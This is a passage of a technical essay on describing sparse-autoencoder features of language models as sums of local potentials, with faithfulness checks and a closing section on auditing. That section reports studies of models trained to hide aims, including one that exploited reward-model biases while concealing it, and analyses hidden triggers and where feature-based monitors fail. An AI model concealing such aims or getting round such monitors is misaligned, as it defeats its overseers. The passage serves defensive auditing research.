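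Koromilas and colleagues measured the strength of the interaction between two features by the length of the pair's vector λ₂·b_ij. Across the roughly 50 million pairs among the 10,000 most active features, this strength had a correlation of 0.06 with how often the two features were active together in a million texts. An ordinary SAE has no interaction terms, so they used the covariance between two features' activations instead, which had a correlation of 0.82 with joint activity.

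### Statistical and computational interaction

Two examples with a pair of on/off features show why these measures can differ so much. If the features are independent, each on half the time, and a later quantity equals z₁·z₂, their Ising coupling is zero. But they interact fully in the computation, since the quantity is 1 only when both are on. If instead the features agree 90% of the time, with each still on half the time, and the later quantity is z₁ + z₂, their Ising coupling is strong, about 1.1, but the effect of each feature doesn't depend on the other.

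The coupling in these examples is a statistical interaction, which is a property of the distribution of activations. A computational interaction, such as the dependence of z₁·z₂ on both features together, is a property of a function. Changing the dataset can change a statistical interaction. It doesn't change a computational interaction, though it may change how often that interaction matters.

The correlation of 0.06 fits this distinction, but the contrast with 0.82 partly follows from the definitions. For features that are rarely active, the covariance is roughly the frequency of joint activity multiplied by the average product of the two features' strengths, so it has to follow the frequency fairly closely. PolySAE's interaction strength has no frequency term because it is computed only from the decoder's weights. Training could still have made it follow frequency by giving the longest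 vectors to the most common pairs, but apparently didn't.

A low correlation also doesn't show that the interactions are meaningful, since random numbers would have a correlation near zero too. This is a concern because of the 64 shared patterns. If two features almost never fire together, training barely constrains their pair vector directly, so its length mostly reflects how each interacts with other features. Koromilas and colleagues find strong interactions between features that rarely fire together especially interesting, but some could be by-products of the shared patterns.

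"Rewriting Neural Network Features as Sums of Local Potentials" checks whether the interactions make sense by giving GPT-4o mini 70,000 pairs with non-negligible strength, along with passages in which both features were active. GPT-4o mini rated how well each passage expressed a combination of the two features, and 8,550 pairs (12%) scored above 0.9. Examples include "genetic" with "mod" in "genetically-modified" and "Canada" with "oil" in an article about the Keystone pipeline. It would help to know how often pairs with weak interactions also score above 0.9, because a passage where both features are active will often seem to combine them.

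They also tried steering GPT-2 small by adding feature directions to its activations. For each of 27 combined concepts, they used 12 prompts and checked how highly the model ranked the intended word. PolySAE's directions improved the rank in 230 of 324 cases compared with no steering, and did better than an ordinary SAE's for 21 of the 27 concepts. But they added only the two single-feature vectors, a_i + a_j, not the pair vector b_ij. The experiment therefore suggests that PolySAE learns better individual directions, but doesn't test whether the interaction terms have the effects their names suggest.

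A decoder describes what the activation vector looks like when certain features are present. The language model never runs the decoder, so even a well-tested one would not describe the model's own computation. Establishing that features interact in the network's computation requires changing them separately and together, then measuring the effect on later layers or on the output.

### Lessons from recorded neurons

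In 2006, Elad Schneidman and colleagues fitted pairwise models to groups of about ten neurons in the retina. According to Bhalla and colleagues, pairwise interactions accounted for the vast majority of the correlations among many neurons. This was encouraging because a pairwise model of ten neurons has only 55 parameters, while a model that includes interactions of every order has 1,023.

Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2008), in *Pairwise maximum entropy models for studying large biological systems*, showed that a pairwise model's success on a small group of neurons need not extend to larger groups. They found a crossover size below which the quality of a pairwise fit does not predict how well such a model would fit the whole system. Most of the neural populations studied by then were smaller than this.

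A pairwise model's good fit to a small group of neurons can mislead, because three or more are rarely active together. Suppose each neuron is active in 2% of short time windows, independently of the others. In a group of ten, three or more are active together in only 0.09% of windows. A pairwise model can reproduce the frequencies of single neurons and pairs exactly, so it will look accurate almost regardless of how triples of neurons interact. In a group of 200, three or more are active together in 76% of windows, so an error in the higher-order interactions would affect most of the data.

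The same reasoning applies to the comparison of similarity measures on nine SAE features. With 64 of 32,768 features active on a typical token, each feature is active on one token in 512 on average. A group of nine such features would average 0.018 active features per token, and a group would need 512 features to average one. These nine features will have been more active on text about days, colours or temperatures, but good results on them are still weak evidence that a pairwise model would describe the whole dictionary.

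In experiments on larger groups of neurons, pairwise terms were not enough. *Searching for Collective Behavior in a Large Network of Sensory Neurons* (Tkačik, Marre and colleagues, 2014) modelled up to 120 neurons in the salamander retina as it responded to films of natural scenes. For 40 or more neurons, the model also needed a term that depends on how many neurons are active at once. This term involves every neuron, so it isn't local, but it is easy to interpret because it needs only one number for each possible count. A similar term would suit an SAE with a fixed number of active features, because the pair couplings would no longer have to account for that constraint.

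Shared input is one source of such higher-order effects. Leen and Shea-Brown (2015), in *A Simple Mechanism for Beyond-Pairwise Correlations in Integrate-and-Fire Neurons*, found that a common fluctuating input to model neurons produces strong correlations that pairwise models can't capture. The unrecorded hub of a star graph causes the same problem. In a language model, the text is a shared input to all the features.

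### Couplings that are not connections

A simulation in *Statistical Physics and Representations in Real and Artificial Neural Networks* (Cocco, Monasson and colleagues, 2017) shows how far fitted couplings can be from the true ones. It included 1,000 place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. The cells stored maps of two environments, and exactly 10% of them were active at any time. The researchers then fitted Ising models to a random sample of 33 cells, roughly as an experimenter with a few electrodes would.

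The fitted couplings between cells with neighbouring locations were about 2 to 3, which is 12 to 18 times the true value of 0.167. These cells fire together mainly because they all respond to the animal's position, and nearly all the cells that represent this position were missing from the sample. The fit attributed the missing cells' combined influence to the few pairs in the sample. Cells with distant locations had negative fitted couplings, although the simulation contained no negative connections. The negative couplings arose because the level of activity was fixed, so one cell could become active only if another fell silent. TopK SAEs impose the same kind of constraint.

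The fitted models still identified which environment the animal was in 92.8% of the time from the 33 cells alone, while models without couplings were right 49.1% of the time, no better than guessing. On recordings from a real rat, the gap was much smaller, at 85% compared with 81%. A pairwise model can therefore predict well even if none of its couplings corresponds to a connection.

In 2020, Abhranil Das and Ila Fiete reported that in strongly interconnected networks, inference methods tend to find connections between cells that are highly correlated but unconnected, even with unlimited data from the whole circuit. The error arises when the fitted model doesn't match how the network works. An Ising model of SAE features has this mismatch, because a transformer computes its activations layer by layer, not through features settling into an equilibrium with one another.

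### Which correlations to keep

If the aim is only to describe the statistics, one can choose the couplings systematically. In *Minimax entropy*, Carcamo, Weaver and colleagues (2025) consider models that reproduce a chosen set of pairwise correlations and are otherwise as random as possible. Each is an Ising model with couplings only between the chosen pairs. Among sets of equal size, the best set gives the model with the lowest entropy, because the model's entropy exceeds that of the true distribution by exactly the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them.

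Finding the best set of pairs is usually impractical because it means fitting a new model for every candidate set. If the pairs must form a tree, Chow and Liu's method easily finds the best one. Carcamo and colleagues also describe an efficient method for a somewhat larger class of graphs that allows some loops.

Pairwise models have been fitted to 45 recordings of about 10,000 neurons each in the visual cortex of mice. The best trees used 0.02% of all pairs and lowered the entropy by 9% compared with treating the neurons as independent. The graphs with loops used 0.04% of the pairs and lowered it by 11%. Randomly chosen pairs gave almost no improvement. Much of the pairwise information is therefore concentrated in a few couplings, which helps anyone trying to interpret them. But the true entropy of 10,000 neurons is unknown, so we can't tell from these figures how much structure the models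 still miss.

This criterion favours common features. A feature active on one token in 10,000 has an entropy of about 0.0015 bits. In a tree, a coupling to it can therefore lower the total by at most that much, even if the other feature is an exact copy. For a feature active on one token in ten, the limit is 0.47 bits. A short list chosen this way would leave out most couplings between rare features, even if those features strongly influence the network's output.

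### From describing features to replacing them

Neither of the two SAE studies rewrites a language model's features as fitted potentials and then runs the model on the result. Bhalla and colleagues use the couplings only to sort features into groups. Their Ising model could generate plausible patterns of active features, but it doesn't take the text as input, so it can't calculate which features should be active on a particular sentence.

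Koromilas and colleagues come closer, because they substitute a sum of low-order terms for something inside the model. They replaced the original activations with PolySAE's reconstruction and measured how much of its predictive performance the language model retained. The score was within 0.003 of an ordinary SAE's in all 12 combinations of model and SAE type, on a scale where 1 means no performance was lost. The interaction terms therefore did not make the substitution noticeably more accurate. They describe how features combine into an activation vector, but an ordinary encoder still computes the features, so what each feature responds to in the text remains unexplained.

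Another approach is to change the network so that each layer's outputs are sums of pair terms. Koromilas and colleagues cite work on bilinear layers, which multiply two weighted sums of their inputs instead of applying a function such as ReLU. Each output is exactly a sum of potentials of order two or less in the layer's inputs, and one can read the couplings from the weights without samples. But the order can double with each further layer, so after five layers a feature may depend on products of up to 32 of the original inputs.

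## Testing whether the rewritten model is faithful

A list of potentials can fit its data closely and still describe the network wrongly. Six checks detect most of the ways this can happen. Those that need the least computation come first, because a model that can't predict held-out outputs isn't worth testing by intervention.

### 1. Error on held-out inputs

The investigator runs the network on inputs not used in the fit and compares its outputs with the sums of potentials. For a model fitted to recorded activations, the equivalent test is to predict each feature from the others on text from new documents.

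A rewritten model can have a small average error and still fail on the inputs where the feature fires. For example, a feature that equals 1 when ten bits are all on and 0 otherwise has 1,024 terms in the zero-sum gauge, each of size 1/1,024. The best pairwise fit over uniform inputs keeps the 56 terms of order two or less. Its root-mean-square error is about 0.03, which is small for a feature that ranges from 0 to 1, but on the only input where the feature fires, the 56 terms add up to about 0.055 instead of 1.

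| Bits on | Share of inputs | True value | Pairwise fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.055 |
| 9 | 1.0% | 0 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 24.6% | 0 | −0.004 |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.035 |

Here the problem shows up in R², which is only 0.05 because the feature itself hardly varies. But R² can miss the same problem if the feature also responds to an eleventh bit, so that its value is x₁₁ plus the conjunction. The pairwise fit then captures x₁₁ exactly and R² rises to 0.996, although the conjunction is still almost entirely missing. Errors reported as a share of the output's range, as in the protein distillations, can hide a missing term in the same way.

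High percentiles can also miss large errors. For the ten-bit feature, the 99.9th percentile of the error is 0.035, but the maximum is 0.945. A test on 1,000 random inputs has a 38% chance of missing the input with the maximum error. Dividing the inputs into regions, for example by the number of bits that are on, and reporting the worst error in each is safer. With text, masks that keep 95% of the words leave a ten-word trigger intact 60% of the time.

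uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for worst cases in published circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that supposedly suffices for some task. In one task, GPT-2 small has to work out who receives an object, as in "Afterwards, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a necklace to". The researchers kept the circuit's own activations and replaced all the others with activations from a different sentence. Over a million pairs of sentences, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that components outside the circuit matter in romantic contexts. An average would not have pointed to this.

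They also calculated that 31,236 independent samples are enough for such a test to put an upper bound on the 99.9th percentile of the error with 99.9% confidence. The bound does not cover the worst 0.1% of inputs, or inputs from any source other than the one sampled.

### 2. Error under a second input distribution

The root-mean-square error of the same pairwise fit rises from 0.03 to 0.56 if each of the ten bits is on 90% of the time instead of half the time. The potentials haven't changed, but the input where they give the wrong value now makes up 35% of the data.

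Simplified models of real networks also match the originals less well on new inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in nested sequences. When they kept only four dimensions of the vectors that determine which tokens an attention head attends to, nearly all predictions stayed the same on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the original network still generalised almost perfectly, but the simplified one often disagreed with it.

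A simplified model can also be unfaithful by performing better than the original. When Friedman and colleagues forced the attention head to attend to only one position, the simplified network did slightly better than the original on sequences nested more deeply than any in training. An investigator should therefore compare the two models' individual predictions as well as their accuracy.

For SAE features, part of the problem is that the dictionary no longer fits the activations. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* that a change such as a switch of language rotates the directions along which activations vary most, while the dictionary's directions stay fixed. They propose rotating the dictionary to match, using unlabelled activations from the new text. This worked at least as well as retraining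 in their tests. The rotation leaves the encoder unchanged, so the same features fire. An Ising model fitted to on/off patterns would therefore have exactly the same couplings before and after the correction, and can't be used to detect that the dictionary was misaligned.

The second distribution should include combinations that are missing from the first. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes a test like this, where concept 1 appears with concept 2, and 2 with 3, but never 1 with 3. Even SAEs trained with the true concepts as labels failed to reconstruct the missing pair. Potentials have a simpler version of this problem. If x₁ and x₃ are never on together in the data, the coupling on x₁x₃ can take any value without changing the fit, and a penalty on large couplings will set it to zero. The list of potentials will then seem to show that x₁ and x₃ don't interact, although the data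 can't show whether they do.

### 3. Variance in the dropped orders

When the potentials predict poorly, the cause may be too few samples or too low an order. Measuring how much variance each order accounts for can distinguish the two, and it doesn't require computing any potentials.

Draw a random input x, then make a second input y by keeping each of x's variables with probability ρ and redrawing it otherwise. If the variables are independent, the average of f(x)·f(y) over many such pairs is

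V₀ + ρ·V₁ + ρ²·V₂ + ρ³·V₃ + …,

where V₀ is the square of the average output and V_k is the variance carried by all the potentials of order k in the gauge of that input distribution. A potential of order k contributes only when all k of its variables keep their values, which happens with probability ρᵏ. Repeating the measurement for several values of ρ gives estimates of V₁, V₂ and perhaps V₃. Higher orders are hard to separate because their powers of ρ look so similar.

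For the ten-bit conjunction, first- and second-order terms account for only 5.4% of the variance, so more data would not make a pairwise model accurate. If they accounted for 95% and the fitted model still had an R² of 0.6, the problem would be in the fitting.

Like average error, this check can miss errors that contribute little to the variance. Once the eleventh bit is added, the dropped orders carry only 0.4% of the variance. The check also requires a function we can query. With only recorded activations, the closest substitute is to compare how often three features fire together with how often the pairwise model predicts they will. For rare features, most of those counts will be close to zero.

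### 4. Interventions

The investigator now switches off a feature inside the network, or sets it to a chosen value, and checks whether a later quantity changes as the potentials predict. Suppose the expansion of an output is 2x₁ + 3x₂ − 4x₁x₂ and both features are on, so the output is 1. Switching off x₁ removes every potential that contains it and leaves 3, so the output should rise by 2, even though the potential on x₁ alone is positive.

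Switching the features off separately and then together tests the coupling between them. The double difference should be −4 if no other potential contains both features. PolySAE's steering experiment did not include this test.

Potentials fitted to recorded activations can fail this test even if they describe the joint distribution perfectly. Suppose feature C responds to French text, and features A and B, computed later, each match C 90% of the time, independently of each other. If C is on half the time, then with −1/+1 variables

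ln P = 1.10·s_A·s_C + 1.10·s_B·s_C − ln Z.

This is exact, with no coupling between A and B. On inputs where A is on, C is on 90% of the time, so B is on 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If we force A on for every input after the network has computed C, C doesn't change, so B is still on 50% of the time.

The 82% comes from conditioning, which means selecting the inputs where A is on. The 50% comes from intervening, which means changing A and leaving everything upstream of it alone. An undirected model gives only conditional probabilities. Its couplings between A and C are the same in both directions, whereas the network computes in one direction.

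Networks that compute in a different order can have exactly the same potentials:

| How the network computes | B on when A happens to be on | B on after forcing A on | A on after forcing B on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C determines A and B | 82% | 50% | 50% |
| A determines C, and C determines B | 82% | 82% | 50% |
| B determines C, and C determines A | 82% | 50% | 82% |

All three assign the same probability to every pattern of A, B and C, so no amount of recorded data can distinguish them. If the SAE has missed C, a fit to A and B alone gives them a coupling of 0.76, even though forcing A on may not change B.

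Knowing which layer each feature comes from settles some of these cases. But all the features of one SAE are computed from the same activation vector, so setting one doesn't change the recorded values of the others, whatever the couplings are. Bhalla and colleagues describe their couplings as direct interactions after conditioning on the other features. This description is statistically correct, but it gives no reason to expect that switching on one feature will switch on another.

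There is more reason to trust an expansion obtained by setting features and running the rest of the network, because its potentials come from interventions. It still needs testing on feature settings left out of the fit.

A failed intervention test isn't always evidence against the potentials. Bhalla and colleagues point out that when a concept lies on a curve, changing a single feature can push the activations off the curve, to values the network never produces by itself. Setting the feature to a value it takes on another real input reduces this risk, but that value may still be unnatural in combination with the other features.

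*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) measures how much the output changes when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations, and finds much smaller changes at later layers. Early layers could have worse reconstructions, or their errors could have more layers in which to grow. To distinguish these explanations, the paper also measures the divergence after zero, one or more further layers. The same measurement on the rewritten model would show whether a discrepancy comes from the potentials or from amplification in later layers.

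Passing the test shows that the potentials predict the effects of the interventions someone tried, but it can't rule out other mechanisms in the original model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that a substitute model can match the original's outputs while computing them differently. So finding no "deception circuit" in the substitute is not evidence that the original has none.

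### 5. Repetition with another seed, mask or gauge

Repeating the whole analysis with different defensible choices shows which results depend on them. Before comparing two lists of potentials, one should convert both to the same gauge. Conversion can't undo a change of mask, such as from a grey patch to a blurred one, because the network then receives different inputs. If results from two masks still disagree after conversion, they depend on what "absent" means.

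Training an SAE with a different random seed can produce different variables. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their initial weights, then paired their features one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times. SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with about 32,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%, and about 35% of the features in one SAE had no match in any of eight others.

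Couplings are less likely than single features to have a counterpart when the seed changes, because a coupling has one only if all its features do. If 30% of features have counterparts, independently of one another, then about 9% of pairs and 3% of triples do. These figures could be higher for features that often fire together.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) reports more encouraging results from 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in another SAE about 75% of the time, but most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. The study compared only decoder directions and used a different model and a smaller dictionary, so its 75% isn't directly comparable with the 30% for Llama.

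The unstable features also mattered less for reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features fire so rarely, and reconstruction still worsened far less than when they removed the stable ones. Together, the unstable features spanned much the same subspace in every SAE, which suggests that each SAE divides up the same region differently. Researchers can keep only the features that recur across seeds, or they can compare predictions about the same change to the activation vector, which doesn't require the features to match.

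Good reconstruction does not guarantee stable features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens of Gemma-2-2B's activations. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was fairly close to that of the 500-million-token SAE, but only 2% of features closely matched its features. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

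Under some conditions, the seed shouldn't matter. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues argue in *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) that if a network represents sparse underlying variables linearly, sparse coding can recover them uniquely apart from their order. Ghosh and colleagues prove a related result for SAEs trained on different amounts of data, assuming that only one set of features minimises the loss and that training finds it. The seed experiments suggest that at least one of these assumptions usually fails.

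Even with fixed units, there may be more than one explanation of how a network works. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It found 85 circuits that each reproduced XOR perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. Networks that had to learn several gates at once had fewer explanations, so single-task toy networks may exaggerate the problem.

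Potentials avoid this particular ambiguity because, in −1/+1 variables, XOR is a constant plus one pair potential, whichever circuit computes it. We therefore can't use the expansion to determine which of the 85 circuits the network uses.

In larger networks, the choice of method can change the conclusion. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for the circuit behind the names task in GPT-2 small using 15,840 combinations of published settings. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and each circuit was summarized in a short statement of which layers performed the task and how many components were involved. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the computation in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late layers. The evaluation metric was the most influential setting, but holding it constant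 lowered the disagreement only to 59%.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) offers a more reassuring explanation for such differences, which is that circuits that look different may share a mechanism. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, varying how common the copied words were. The circuits looked different but worked on one another's inputs. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Mahale tested whether this could explain the disagreement in GPT-2, but found that the circuits' behaviour agreed barely more than chance. Both results can be right, because Makou and colleagues changed only the inputs while Mahale changed the method.

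When two lists of potentials differ, the first check should be whether they make the same predictions. Selecting only the largest potentials also exaggerates small differences. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) describes the same problem in circuits, where importance scores vary from input to input and a cutoff turns small fluctuations into different structures. Reporting how often each potential is selected over repeated runs would show which ones are close to the cutoff.

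### 6. Controls with random weights or shuffled activations

The last check is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If its potentials are as short and readable as the trained network's, readability isn't evidence about training. This control doesn't test faithfulness, since a rewriting of a random network can be perfectly faithful.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In many settings, a language model could explain the resulting features about as well as those of the trained models. However, features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety of words, while those in the random models still responded to only one or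 a few. A control is therefore more informative if it compares both the explanation scores and what the features respond to.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE instead, for example by fixing the decoder's directions at their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On targeted edits to the model's behaviour, the partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. On artificial data with known features, some much more common than others, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining 71% of the variance. Readable features and good reconstruction are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right variables, and if the variables are wrong, the potentials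 built on them will be wrong too.

A random baseline has to match the real analysis in size. Mahale's circuits at first seemed less consistent than randomly chosen ones, with 73% disagreement compared with 68%. Among circuits of equal size, Mahale's were more consistent, with 27% disagreement compared with 42%. A random baseline for potentials should likewise have the same number of terms at each order as the potentials being tested.

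For couplings fitted to recorded activations, one can shuffle each feature's column separately and fit the couplings again. Shuffling keeps how often each feature fires but destroys every real dependence, so any couplings fitted to the shuffled data are noise, and their sizes suggest a threshold for the real ones. This test is too lenient for two reasons. First, shuffling breaks up runs of related tokens, which make chance coincidences more common. Shifting each column by a random number of positions instead preserves most of these runs. Second, shuffling changes the number of active features per token, which TopK SAEs hold fixed. To preserve that number, one can repeatedly find two tokens that each have a different one of the same two features active, and swap those features between the tokens. If the negative couplings between weekday features are no stronger than those fitted to data shuffled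 this way, they probably come from the SAE's limit on active features.

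## What an auditor could do with the potentials

An audit checks a model for unwanted behaviour or hidden aims, before or after its release. The auditor usually doesn't know in advance what the problem is. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained language models to behave in 14 undesirable ways in order to compare auditing tools. For example, some models favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

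None of the audits discussed below used a random-field model of features, and it seems no other published audit has. We therefore have to judge how potentials could help auditors by looking at their mathematical properties and at how well related tools, mainly SAEs, have worked in audits.

### Listing what drives a decision

Suppose a model that screens job applications rejects a candidate. The auditor masks different parts of the application, records the rejection score each time, and expands the score into a sum of potentials. The potentials might be 0.2 for a career gap, 0.1 for a graduation date in the 1980s, and 1.5 for the two together. The auditor can see that the score depends mostly on the combination and predict that deleting the gap will lower it by 1.7. The gap's Shapley value, which includes only half of the pair potential, would be 0.95.

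Such a list covers one decision, but an auditor looking for a hidden aim has to find what many decisions have in common. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. This version had first been trained on fabricated documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Further training had taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), its odd habits included putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips.

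Automated auditors using an SAE found features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of exploiting reward models. So potentials built on those features could connect "recipe" with "chocolate", but they wouldn't explain why a model that adds chocolate also asks for tips.

### Finding a rare trigger

Suppose a model writes insecure code only when three particular features are active together. If each fires on one token in 1,000, independently of the others, all three fire together about once in a billion tokens. A record of 500 million tokens has a 61% chance of containing no example, in which case no fit to that record could find the trigger.

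An auditor who can set features directly doesn't have to wait for an input that happens to turn on all three features of a trigger. If the auditor has narrowed the search to 50 features, testing every triple takes 19,600 runs, but changing the reference reduces this to 51. When the reference has all features off, the trigger is a single third-order potential, as with the three-bit neuron. When the reference has all 50 on, the trigger also appears in the single-variable potentials, because switching off any one of its three features stops the behaviour. The auditor can therefore find it with one run that has all 50 features on and 50 runs that each switch one off.

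This fails if one of the other 47 features suppresses the behaviour, or if forcing 50 features on stops the network from behaving normally. Switching on a random half of them in each run distorts the activations less, and about one run in eight will include all three trigger features. After about 100 runs, those three will usually stand out because they were on in every run that produced insecure code.

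The harder part is narrowing 24,576 features down to 50. In the AuditBench models that praised only Anthropic's researchers, none of the tools that inspect or change a model's activations helped the auditor find the condition. When another tool made the model write the user's messages instead of its own replies, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the auditor identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor could use this kind of tool to get candidates and then use potentials to check which combination matters.

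An auditor could also look for dormant triggers by reading the connections between features directly from the network's weights. A strong connection between two features that never fire together could be a dormant trigger, but it is more likely to be a by-product of how the network stores features. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains why. A network represents far more features than its activation vectors have dimensions, so the features have to share dimensions, and large weights can then join features that never interact on real data. The group had previously found that many of the connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. To find out whether a connection is a trigger, the auditor has to switch both features on and look at the output.

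### Flagging unusual combinations of features

A monitor could use an Ising model of the features to score each token's pattern of activity and alert someone when the modelled probability is very low. The partition function is the same for every pattern, so the monitor can rank patterns without computing it. If each feature is coded as 0 or 1, only active features contribute to the score. For a token with 50 active features, the score is a sum of 50 single-variable terms and 1,225 couplings, which a computer can add up almost instantly.

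But low probability mostly reflects rare features. Suppose two features each fire on 1% of tokens, and fire together a hundred times less often than they would if they were independent. If one is already active, adding the other lowers the log-probability by 9.2, half because the other feature is uncommon and half because the two exclude each other. An ordinary feature that fires on one token in 100,000, such as one for an obscure plant, lowers it by 11.5. The monitor would therefore rate a mention of the plant as more suspicious than two features that almost never occur together.

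An auditor can remove this effect by subtracting the log-probability that each pattern would have if all features were independent. The forbidden pair then scores −4.6 and the plant scores about zero. The monitor still depends on the couplings, and negative couplings between rare features are the hardest to estimate from recorded activations. Even an accurate monitor would need a strict threshold, because on a service that processes 10 billion tokens a day, flagging one token in a million produces 10,000 daily alerts.

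Unwanted behaviour may also be common. Sheshadri and colleagues found that flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond appeared in ordinary conversations with models trained to do these things. If someone fits the Ising model to such a model's own activations, the patterns behind flattery will count as normal. Fitting the Ising model to activations from an earlier version could reveal what later training changed, provided the same dictionary of features describes both versions.

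### Supporting a guarantee over all inputs

An auditor might want to prove that a model's score for some dangerous action stays below a limit on every possible input. To do this with the potentials, the auditor needs the largest value of their sum, f̂, and a number ε that the error of f̂ never exceeds. The network's score can then never exceed the largest value of f̂ plus ε.

Adding up the largest value of each potential gives an upper limit on f̂, but often a very loose one. For example, if three variables each equal −1 or +1 and f̂ = −(s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₁s₃), each term can reach 1, so the limit is 3. But at least two of the variables must be equal, so the true maximum is 1. With 100 variables and the same potential on every pair, the limit is 4,950 and the true maximum is 50.

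The error is a more serious difficulty because ε has to bound it on every input. Sampling can't establish that, since the largest error may occur on a single rare input, as it did for the ten-bit conjunction. An auditor who could prove a small ε for a large network could probably use the same technique to bound the network's score without the potentials.

A guarantee would also cover only the inputs described by the variables, such as the masked versions of one prompt.

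### Why local potentials don't give global answers

An auditor may also want to know how often a feature for "this is a test" and one for "hide this" are active together. If the combination is too rare to estimate by counting, a fitted random field could in principle supply its probability. This probability is a marginal, the probability that a few variables take particular values whatever the others do. Calculating it directly requires adding up the probabilities of all configurations of the remaining variables. With 100 remaining features, there are 2¹⁰⁰ configurations, and a computer that handled 10¹⁴ per second would take about 400 million years.

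Better algorithms help only for some graphs. No known algorithm efficiently computes marginals or the partition function for every Ising model. Finding the most probable configuration is NP-hard, so most computer scientists believe no efficient method for it exists. Although each potential is easy to read, their combined effect can therefore be very hard to compute.

In a chain, one can sum out the variables one at a time. Summing over x₁ leaves a function of x₂, summing over x₂ leaves a function of x₃, and so on, so a chain of 100 binary variables takes 99 small sums instead of one sum over 2¹⁰⁰ terms. On other graphs, summing out a variable joins its neighbours, so the resulting functions can depend on more variables. A graph's treewidth is the largest number of neighbours any variable has when it is summed out, using the order that makes this number smallest. It is 1 for a tree, 2 for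 a ring, k for a k × k grid and n − 1 when all n variables are joined.

Exact calculation takes about n·2^(w + 1) operations for n features and treewidth w. The following times and memory requirements assume 24,576 features, four bytes per entry and 10¹⁴ operations per second.

| Treewidth | Largest table to store | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 8 megabytes | Less than a millisecond |
| 40 | 9 terabytes | 9 minutes |
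| 60 | 9 exabytes | 18 years |

The treewidth can be large even when each feature has few neighbours. In a random graph where every feature has three neighbours, it typically grows in proportion to the number of features, which makes exact calculation infeasible for a whole dictionary. Exact calculation would be easy if the features fell into separate groups of about 20. The groups that Bhalla and colleagues found with Ising couplings make this idea attractive, but they were not cleanly separated in Llama. Recording a shared cause, such as the topic of the document, also helps, and it raises the treewidth by at most one even if it is a neighbour of every feature.

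The signs of the couplings can also make some calculations easier. If every pair coupling is positive or zero, a standard network-flow algorithm finds the most probable configuration efficiently. If the single-variable potentials also all push in the same direction, one can approximate the partition function as closely as desired in reasonable time, as Mark Jerrum and Alistair Sinclair proved in 1993. SAE features usually have couplings of both signs, so neither result applies to them.

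The auditor therefore has to approximate. The most common method is to sample from the model by repeatedly updating one variable at a time. Estimating a probability of one in a million to within about 10% takes around 100 million independent samples. Successive samples are rarely independent, and with strong couplings the process can get stuck. In the star graph with 1,000 leaves and a coupling of 1 to the hub, a hub that starts at plus will in practice never switch to minus. Each leaf will then be plus in about 88% of the samples, although the true probability is 50% by symmetry.

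Mean-field methods, which treat the variables as independent but adjust each one to the average effect of the others, are much faster and give a lower limit on ln Z. Belief propagation passes messages between neighbours and is exact on trees, but on graphs with loops it can give wrong answers or fail to converge. Small relative errors in ln Z can cause large errors in the probabilities, which depend on its exponential. If ln Z is about 1,000 and the estimate is off by 0.5%, every probability calculated from it is off by a factor of about 150. An auditor could still use these methods to decide what to investigate, but not to certify that a dangerous combination is rare.

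### The case for and against potentials

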